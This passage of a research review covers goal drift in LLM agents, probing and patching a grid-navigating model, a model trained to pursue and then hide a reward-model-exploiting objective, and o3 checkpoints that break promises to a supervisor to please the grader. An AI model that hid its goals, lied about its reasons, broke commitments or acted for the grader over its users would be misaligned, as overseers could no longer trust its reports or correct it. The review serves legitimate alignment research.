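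The researchers tested several explanations for the drift. One was that the original instruction had become too distant. When they replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift was much lower in nearly every case. Another was that the portfolio had become too complicated. When they kept the portfolio but deleted the history of how the agent had built it, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. These results suggest that drift depends more on what the history contains than on its length or the difficulty of the task.

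The researchers favour pattern-matching as the explanation, meaning that the model continues the behaviour it sees in its context. To test this, they replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless sentences and left the incoming messages unchanged. The more of these responses the context contained, the worse the agent did afterwards, and the models that had drifted most before tended to decline most. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence "only suggestive".

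Pattern-matching could also explain why agents did well under pressure alone. An agent that has bought low-emission shares for ten quarters can keep meeting its goal by repeating its past choices. Its good record is therefore weak evidence that it would return to its goal after a necessary detour. Real jobs often require such detours, such as repairing a tool before using it.

### Why a goal in a prompt can fade

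The CoinRun agent's tendency to go right was built into its weights. Its input was only the current screen, so its earlier moves could not gradually shift it toward going left. A language-model agent's input includes both its prompted goal and everything that has happened since, and all of this text affects its next action. Pretraining taught the model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a long record of seeking profit is strong evidence that more profit-seeking comes next.

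A simple calculation shows how this could happen even if the instruction never loses its force. Suppose that $p$ is the probability that the agent acts on its original goal after $n$ steps spent on another one, and that

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = 4 - 0.1n.$$

The 4 is the effect of the instruction, and each contrary step subtracts 0.1. With these invented numbers, the agent follows its original goal 98 per cent of the time at first, 92 per cent after 16 contrary steps and 8 per cent after 64. The instruction's effect stays the same, but the contrary steps eventually outweigh it.

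A prompted goal can also disappear. When a session becomes too long for the model's context, the software around the model often replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that compaction can silently erase safety constraints in long-running agents. Even when a constraint remains in the context, a model can recall it correctly and still break it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) set out to measure this gap between recall and behavior.

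A tendency in a model's weights doesn't depend on the context, so it can persist when the prompt conflicts with it. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code argued against the rule. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while the comments argued for checking again for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model showed little drift. The researchers conclude that agents abandon rules more readily when the rules conflict with values learned in training.

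A model can also act against its learned values. Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule that protected users' privacy after reading code comments about the usefulness of complete data. Such drift isn't always clearly a failure, since some comments looked like warnings from a security reviewer or a regulator, and an employer might be glad that an agent heeded them. But an agent that heeds such comments lets anyone who can add one to the code override the employer's instructions.

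### What newer models do

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With profit as their goal, these models showed practically no drift during 30 quarters of pressure, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its record in their context. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did when the record included a 32-quarter detour. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old shares, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had.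 This result is better evidence for pattern-matching than the meaningless sentences were, because the same models had kept to their goal when the record was their own.

The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients first while messages urged them to prioritize by medical need. Most of the newer models recovered there after taking over, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

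Menon and colleagues also tried something close to the test that Soares's argument called for. Halfway through, after 15 quarters, they replaced profit with low emissions in the system prompt without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The old goal probably persisted because their earlier trades were still in the context, and not because anything in the weights had made it the models' own, since the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting switched readily.

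Drift can also arise when several agents share a job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "drift" for any case in which a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall goal. Its example is an agent that checks answers and rejects correct ones because it is too intent on blocking every doubtful answer.

Later models can keep a business going for much longer than 30 steps. In the year-long version of *StoreBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored above 0.96. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.783, and in one of its nine attempts declared the shop complete on day 185 and stopped. Models do worse in *CEO-Bench* (2026), where they run a simulated startup against competitors. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the million dollars they started with, and none did as well as a simple program with fixed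 rules.

Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, became more passive once it had built up some cash, and lost all its customers partway through. It may have stopped trying or failed to foresee the effects of doing less, and we can't tell which from its final balance. Everitt's method could help by testing separately how well the model forecasts demand and sets prices. Nobody seems to have repeated Everitt's tests with the models of 2026 yet.

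## A language model finding its way through a grid

An agent that takes a wrong turn may have given up on its goal, or it may be mistaken about where the goal is. In the block-tower tests, Everitt's group separated ability from effort by testing each ability on its own. Arghal and colleagues instead looked for a model's internal representation of the task and checked whether its mistakes made sense given that representation.

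Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it acts. It had to cross a square grid to a goal, one step at a time. At every step it received the whole grid as text, with one token per cell: A for its position, G for the goal, and other symbols for walls and open floor. The researchers prompted it to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it answered UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. They found the shortest routes with a standard search algorithm and counted a move as correct if it lay on one of them.

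The grids had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side and ranged from empty rooms to mazes without loops. Over 3,000 runs, the share of correct moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent in empty rooms to 66.6 per cent in full mazes. We would expect this from an agent that is trying to reach G but has trouble working out long routes.

The researchers also rotated, mirrored and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. They conclude that the agent responds to the task and not to incidental features of a layout, but the test is weaker evidence than it seems because the original grids were random. A model that favoured steps to the right would do worse on some grids after mirroring and better on others, so its average might not change.

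The agent also never had to remember anything, because the prompt always showed the whole grid. When the researchers hid the cells it had not yet come near, it doubled back needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. Most real jobs are more like the version with hidden cells.

### A key that opened nothing

In one variant, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it could handle a necessary detour. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of its moves, 97.2 per cent were optimal, and 75 per cent of the rest went towards the key. The paper gives no baseline for the 75 per cent, and in an open room roughly half of all possible moves bring the agent closer to any given object.

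In a third variant, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grids without a key. With only about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in a game, and that the prompt's goal did not fully suppress this association. A simpler possibility is that the model was following an instruction that no longer applied. The prompt for these variants explained keys and doors at length, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Running the test again without that passage would help separate the two explanations. The answer matters to people who reuse one long prompt for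 many jobs, since some of its instructions will be irrelevant to any particular job.

### Reading a map from the activations

The researchers next trained probes on the model's activations from the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. The researchers repeated this for every cell to produce what they call a *cognitive map*.

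On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with one hidden layer classified 75.7 per cent of cells correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues' conference poster gives 74.7 and 31.6 per cent for this size, and 39.1 per cent for the linear probe on the largest grids. The gap is wide either way, and the researchers conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But a hidden layer also lets the probe compute more itself. Forty of the 121 cells belong to the outer wall, so a probe that has the grid's size and a cell's coordinates can get a third of the map right without using anything else in the activations.

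The probe's map is imprecise, but it shows that the activations contain the goal's approximate position. On the largest grids, the probe labelled the true goal cell "goal" 87 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent of the cells with that label were the goal, so it marked about a dozen cells per grid. The cell it scored as most likely to be the goal was correct in 80 per cent of the smallest grids and 20 per cent of the largest. On the largest grids, that cell was still less than two steps from the goal on average, whereas two random cells in a grid of that size are about nine steps apart.

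After the model reasoned, accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, and the probe found the goal cell 56 per cent of the time instead of 83. A separate probe for the distance to the goal became slightly more accurate, its average error falling from 3.16 to 2.67 steps. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the activations from describing the surroundings to choosing the next move.

None of this shows that the model represents G *as its goal*, because the letter is in the prompt the model has just read. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, repeats a general warning that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. A useful baseline here would be the same grids with a different request, such as counting the walls. If the probe found G equally well, we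 could conclude only that the model keeps track of unusual letters.

### Mistakes that fit the decoded map

The researchers then asked whether the agent's moves were right according to the decoded map. The small invented grid below shows how a move can be wrong on the true grid but right on the decoded one. X is a wall and a dot is open floor.

```
True grid            Decoded map

X X X X X X X        X X X X X X X
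X . . A . . X        X . . A . . X
X . X X X . X        X . X X X . X
X . G . . . X        X . . . G . X
X X X X X X X        X X X X X X X
```

On the true grid, the agent reaches G in five steps if it starts by going left and in seven if it starts by going right. The decoded map puts G two cells further to the right, which reverses the two numbers. If the agent goes right, it has made a mistake, but one that would be the best move if G were where the map puts it. *Recovery* is the share of mistakes that fit the map in this way:

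$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{moves wrong on the true grid but right on the decoded map}}{\text{moves wrong on the true grid}}$$

It averaged 57.9 per cent, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If so, when an agent fails, the user might do better to describe the situation more clearly than to stress the goal.

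The 57.9 per cent is the unweighted average of five figures, one for each grid size, ranging from 42.4 to 74.2 per cent. Small grids count as much as large ones, although the agent made far fewer mistakes on them. Weighting each figure by its error rate gives about 63 per cent. Doing the same with the figures for different wall densities gives about 51 per cent, so the data allow nothing more precise than "somewhat more than half".

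A larger problem is that neither the paper nor its appendix gives the recovery rate expected by chance. In the grid above, going up or down hits a wall, so the only mistake that moves the agent is going right. If the goal were placed at random in one of the 11 other open cells, going right would be a best move for 6 of them. A map with a randomly placed goal would therefore "recover" this mistake 55 per cent of the time. That figure applies to one corridor, and the real chance level could be well below it, since grids differ and decoded maps are usually close to the truth. We could estimate it by moving the goal on the true grid as far as the probe typically misplaces it, but in a random direction, and counting how many mistakes the altered grid explains.

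The appendix does report the reverse figure, the share of moves that are wrong on the decoded map but right on the true grid. It is 86.6 per cent on the smallest grids and 61.1 per cent on the largest. Combining these with the other percentages in the paper gives roughly the following:

| Moves out of every 100 | 7-by-7 grids | 15-by-15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 88.7 | 65.6 |
| Right only on the true grid | 8.6 | 13.1 |
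| Right only on the decoded map | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| Wrong on both | 1.4 | 8.5 |

If the model acted on the map that the probe decodes, that map should predict its moves better than the true grid does. It doesn't at any grid size. It predicts them clearly worse on small grids and about equally well on the largest. The researchers answer that picking only the likeliest cell discards the model's uncertainty. When they counted a move as right if it was right for any of the three, five or ten likeliest positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid did. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as right for any agent, even one that moves at random. A fair comparison would add the same number of nearby positions to the true grid.

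Mistaken beliefs may still explain many of the failures, but the 57.9 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

### Decoding the next ten moves

A goal should affect more than the next step, so the researchers also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same three tokens. The decoder predicted all ten at once, which kept it from using earlier guesses to invent a sensible continuation. Using activations from after the agent's reasoning, it got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent using those from before reasoning and 25 per cent for a random guess. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning worked better, with the decoder getting all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases.

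Agents often walk in straight lines, so random guessing, which would get five moves in a row right only 0.1 per cent of the time ($0.25^5$), is too low a baseline. If an agent repeated its previous move 70 per cent of the time, a decoder that found the first move 41.5 per cent of the time and then predicted the same move four more times would get all five right in about 10 per cent of cases ($0.415 \times 0.7^4$). So the 7.3 per cent need not reflect any plan beyond the first step. The Sokoban plans were better evidence, because they went around obstacles and editing them changed the route.

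Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that, in general, being able to decode a model's future output does not show that the model planned it. If a model always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its output would be very predictable without any planning. For planning, they require an internal representation of a later word that meets two conditions. It must cause the model to write that word, and it must also cause the model to write something earlier that leads up to it. In the grid, the second condition would mean that a representation of G causes the agent to take a first step that is useful only because it leads to G.

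### What patching changed

Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, the technique used on the maze-solving agent. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. They copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other. Copying them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, whether the patch covered the grid's tokens or the tokens that the probes read. Copying them at all layers at once did change the move, provided the patch covered the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer.

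The successful patches are weak evidence about goals. Replacing the grid's activations at every layer is much like showing the model the other grid, and replacing the final token's activations at every layer is close to giving it the other grid's answer. The failed patches don't rule out that the model uses the goal's position, since it might hold that information in several layers and use whichever copies remain. In 144 control attempts, where the two grids had the same best move, patching left the move unchanged, so it did not simply disrupt the model's processing.

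An experiment with rhyming couplets suggests another reason why a single-layer patch might fail. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet and trained probes on the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each of three families, the probes could predict the word that would end the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Up to 63 per cent of completions switched to the new rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models kept attending to the word they had to rhyme with and did not use the rhyme information at the line break. GPT-OSS-20B can likewise attend to the letter G whenever it needs to, so the map that the probes read may be a by-product.

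### How to tell a goal from a landmark

In these grids G always marked the goal, so a probe for "the letter G" and a probe for "where the agent should go" would give the same answers, much as going to the coin and going to the wall looked the same in CoinRun. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a grid with two marked cells and an instruction that names one of them. If they then changed only the instruction, a representation of the goal should switch to the other cell. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes such a test for robots controlled by language instructions. After training a probe on the height of the object the robot must pick up, researchers can replace "red mug" with "blue bowl" in the instruction, and a probe that had only learned to find red mugs would fail.

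The represented position must also pass the editing test used on the maze and Sokoban agents. Editing it to a new cell should send the agent there from many starting points and around any walls in the way. *Searching for Goals* also looks for a long-run change in an agent's behaviour. Changing a single step is not enough, because an edit that only made "LEFT" more likely would also change a single step.

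Some goals don't appear in the input, so a probe that finds them hasn't just found what the model read. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a small transformer that learned to predict the behaviour of goal-seeking agents. Its training data didn't label the agents' subgoals, but a linear probe could identify them with about 50 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, up from 30 per cent in the early ones. The model must have inferred these subgoals, though they are the goals of the agents it was predicting.

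### Knowing where the wall is and walking into it

In October 2026, several of the same researchers returned to GPT-OSS-20B with a more detailed method. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used one 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door, and analysed 3,194 moves. They trained probes for the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They also estimated how much the agent valued each state by fitting a simple model to the moves it made. The *belief-action gap* combines the two estimates:

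$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\hat q$ is the decoded belief about the current state, $T(s,a)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to, and $g$ is the estimated value of that state. $R$ is 0 if the agent made the best move given its decoded beliefs, and grows as the move gets worse by that standard.

Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the decoded position became less accurate. It matched the exact cell in 34.8 per cent of unfamiliar states before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after. Reasoning therefore seems to help the model act on what it has read rather than read the grid more accurately. However, the gap is only as reliable as the estimated values, which predicted just 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, so part of the improvement may come from a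 better fit. Because the goal never moved, the experiment also cannot show whether the model represents the goal's position.

Questioning the model gives more direct evidence. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked and chose that direction anyway. When the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose, its preferred move usually settled about halfway through. The preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with one of its answers about the grid switching between right and wrong. So the model can fail even when it has the relevant facts, and a clearer description of the task would not fix that kind of failure.

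Editing the reasoning text strongly affected the model's choice of move. When the researchers gave the model one situation with part of its reasoning about another, it put a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 on the move that reasoning had originally led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 on the move it had originally made in the given situation. Adding one sentence in favour of its second choice switched its preference every time if it had been less than 70 per cent sure of its first choice, and 62.5 per cent of the time if it had been at least 95 per cent sure.

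Edits to the activations had much less effect. A steering vector, which is added to the activations to push the model towards a particular move, produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, and a random vector did so just as often. Replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens redirected the model in 20.8 per cent of cases. Okcu and colleagues point out that other edits might work better. But for this model, a wrong sentence in the written reasoning is more likely to make a task fail than any single internal signal found so far.

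### Edits that work in other models

Researchers have had more success finding planning in smaller decisions. In one task, Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model must already have settled on "accountant". They found internal features that represented the later word. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an". Strengthening them improved models that had been failing, while strengthening random features did not help. Only the largest model tested this way, with 14 billion parameters, was reliably right. In rhyming couplets, the models often chose a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Any planning these models do appears to reach only a few words ahead, much less than a route through a maze would require.

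A larger model gave a stronger result. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. They then changed a few words in a description, converted both versions into activations, and took the difference as a vector. In Claude Opus 4.6, they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the couplet changed to match about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector.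 The edit didn't specify an odd or even answer, so it probably changed the model's choice by changing how it interpreted the formula. This meets the read-and-edit standard for a consideration that guides one choice, but not for a goal that lasts through a long task.

Steering can also change whether a model decides to use a tool. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes probes that detect this decision before the model begins to reason, and steering that suppresses or adds the decision to see how the reasoning changes. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a vector for this decision that also works for other tools and subjects. A coding agent makes such decisions constantly, but deciding to run a program is a step that can serve many different goals.

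Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something like the CoinRun critic, which estimated future reward. They found that fewer than 1 per cent of the values in a layer were enough to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Setting these "value neurons" to zero in one layer at a time cut a model's score on a mathematics test from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent on average. Setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference, and in a related test removing the value neurons hardly affected factual recall. The model evidently needs these neurons for reasoning, but that doesn't establish that it uses them to judge its chances of success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they picked may simply have unusually large activations.

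A probe can help someone supervise an agent even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports on a Qwen2.5-7B agent doing simulated household tasks. Linear probes identified the type of task the agent was working on with 83.4 per cent accuracy, and predicted three steps ahead whether it would fail. Given one run that failed and one that succeeded, the probe ranked the failing run as riskier almost 99 per cent of the time. This warning is enough for a supervisor to pause the job and restart it from an earlier step. But correcting the agent by editing its activations would require knowing which activations it acts on.

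## Models that work for the grader

The grid agent and the fund managers got their goals from a prompt. Reinforcement learning might also give a language model a goal that no prompt mentions, such as getting a high score from whatever grades its answers. Users would find this hard to notice, because a model with this goal usually does good work when that raises its score.

### A goal put there on purpose

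People who search a model for hidden goals rarely know whether it has one, so for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have one. Its goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that stand in for human judges in post-training. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. The three teams that had access to its weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

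Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores for chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and film recommendations. This stage taught the model about these biases without rewarding it for acting on them.

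The researchers then sampled several answers to each of many ordinary requests and scored every answer by how many biases it exploited. They paired the highest-scoring answers with the lowest-scoring ones and used *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Marks and colleagues had used reinforcement learning at this stage. The new training covered 46 biases and excluded every example to which any of five other biases applied.

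Those five biases served the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun. A model that had only picked up 46 habits would have no reason to exploit these five, but this training made the model exploit them more often too. It knew about them only from the documents, so it had probably learned something like "do what reward models prefer" and applied it to what it had read. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised worse, perhaps because it never saw how they differed from low-scoring ones.

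Finally, the researchers trained the model to conceal its goal. Before this stage, when a user asked why it had written odds of 1:28 next to a percentage, it correctly blamed a bias in reward models. Afterwards it said that it found odds a helpful way to express probabilities. Confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the goal. On the original model, having it write the user's next message had revealed something about the goal in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it complete a text about an assistant with strange habits had done so in 11.4 per cent. Neither method worked after the model was trained to conceal its goal.

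Sheshadri and colleagues had more success looking inside the model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. One feature was active when the model recommended a film, added a needless decimal or urged the user to vote, and also when it read the invented documents. These otherwise unrelated habits therefore have something in common inside the network. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology. The researchers also do not know whether the feature would have helped a team find the goal without being told it. They report no test of whether switching it off stops the habits, so this evidence falls short of the read-and-edit standard that the maze experiments met.

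### Telling the user's model from the grader's

The hidden-objective model shows that training can produce a general aim of pleasing a grader, but its makers intended that result. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) asked whether such an aim also arises when nobody intends it. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a test suite or a program that monitors the model after release.

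Suppose a user wants working code and the grader rewards it. A model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader will write the same program and receive the same reward, so training cannot favour either. They will behave differently only when they predict that the grader will reward something other than what the user wants.

The simplest way to give a model a belief about what its grader rewards is to put it in the prompt. When a user asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, it answered 4, because a stray block of metadata suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers. But capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its answer alone would have looked like loyalty to the user.

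A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it is working for the grader either. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of runs and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. They therefore acted for the grader without writing about it in at least 7 per cent of runs.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They had a language model write thousands of blog posts, memos, papers and other documents set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to code with single quotation marks. They then fine-tuned the model under study on about 4,600 of these documents with the ordinary next-token loss, so that it would treat the claim as background knowledge. The documents describe only what the grader rewards. If they had also described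 AI models complying, the model under study might simply have imitated that behavior.

One new belief is not enough, because a model that reads about the grader's taste might infer that users share it. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers dealt with this by teaching each model two opposing preferences at once. In one copy of the model, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another party $D$ prefers its opposite, and in the second copy they swap:

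$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the share of the model's outputs that have feature $f$. The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows $D$, and near zero for one that favours neither.

### The broken promise

The o3 checkpoints came from a training run meant only to improve capabilities. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds it needs the tool to finish a coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

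| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For their results on coding style, the researchers compare the logarithms of the odds, because a rate that is already near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. Doing the same here gives the late checkpoint a gap of

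$$\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \ln\frac{0.09}{0.91} \approx 4.2,$$

compared with about 0.75 for the early one. In other words, changing the belief multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise by about 68, and the early checkpoint's by about 2.

The 87 per cent is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it was given any documents, so the documents saying that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour, perhaps because it already expected that. The documents saying that the grader rewards honesty account for nearly all the difference between the two conditions, even though the leadership wanted the task finished in the honesty condition. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often with either set of documents than with none, probably because both sets drew its attention to honesty. The gap between the two conditions is more informative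 than either percentage because it largely removes effects that the two sets share.

In one run the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it could not do the task, then wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It reasoned that the unit tests would fail, made the promise and broke it. It seems to have treated the leadership's wish mainly as a clue to what might be graded. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

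Most of their evidence concerns coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where a model has little reason of its own to prefer either option. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which they included as a party the model would hardly care about. For each of four checkpoints, they fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's lead over each of the other three parties grew during training, while the gaps among those three changed much less.

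The flat gaps are weaker support than they appear. If later checkpoints have simply learned the documents better, a model that cares equally about users and EU law would still show no gap between them, while a slight existing preference for the grader would become more visible. Højmark and colleagues considered this explanation and several others separately and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

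The increase was also uneven. It was clear for short Python problems and in the promise test, but mixed for coding tasks with a moral dilemma and for programming benchmark exercises that an agent solves over many steps. The multi-step exercises most resemble the work people delegate. The researchers suggest that such tasks may provoke less reward-seeking, or that the models recalled the documents less often while doing them.

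### How far to trust the measure

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, the grader and the leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the gaps always favoured the party each version was trained to please, and the grader version preferred the grader to users by 81 points. But on the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. That is plausible, but it means that a small positive gap is weak evidence by itself, and that comparing two versions of a model is safer than relying on one version's score.

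They made such a comparison with a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap for a similar version of Kimi K2.5 rose only from 2 to 15. A model could cheat without seeking reward if it had learned only a single trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. The gpt-oss-120b model had evidently learned something broader, because the documents were about a harmless matter of style and did not mention these tricks.

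The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, which is the most important limit of this evidence. Developers use safety training to teach a model to be honest and to prioritize instructions according to who gave them, so the o3 that people used may have behaved quite differently. The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released after safety training, still had a 33-point gap, which suggests that such training does not always remove the preference for the grader. But that figure covers only one style feature in short problems.

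Good results on safety tests would not show whether a model is a reward-seeker, since a reward-seeker would also try to do what the tests reward. Researchers at OpenAI report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at beneficial traits, improved results on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and held up under adversarial pressure. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can instil broad habits other than cheating, but benchmarks are graded too, so the model may be behaving well in order to score well. Giving it opposing beliefs about its graders and its users would help to show why it behaves well.

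The result may also be specific to some models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or training that was too uniform, or the o3 run may have been unusual. Højmark and colleagues studied four checkpoints from a single run, and testing more outputs from those checkpoints cannot show what another run would produce.

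Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic that a monitor reading activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Anthropic describes the changes as mostly superficial, affecting habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. The steering experiment shows that a representation of the grader can affect what a model does, though a model can be aware of a grader without working for it.

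### Why training might favour it

Language models are the harder case for Turner's argument, because they already know about graders when reinforcement learning begins. Thinking about the grader can then help a model earn reward, and when it does, training would strengthen that thinking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes mathematically how such traits spread. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, because almost every environment has a grader.

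An example with invented numbers shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose a model can earn reward through a trick that suits one kind of task, or by working out what the grader checks. At first the trick is 1,000 times as common. Training makes 1,000 updates, and each one that rewards a strategy multiplies that strategy's weight by 1.01. With one kind of task, both strategies grow equally and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. With ten kinds, each needs its own trick, which is rewarded in only 100 updates and grows by a factor of 2.7. Reasoning about the grader is rewarded in all 1,000 and grows by a factor of about 21,000, so it ends up nearly eight times as common as the right trick for any given task. The example overstates the rare strategy's growth, since training can reinforce only what the model tries.

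*Physics of RL* explores a similar idea with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start of training, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to dominate by the end. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

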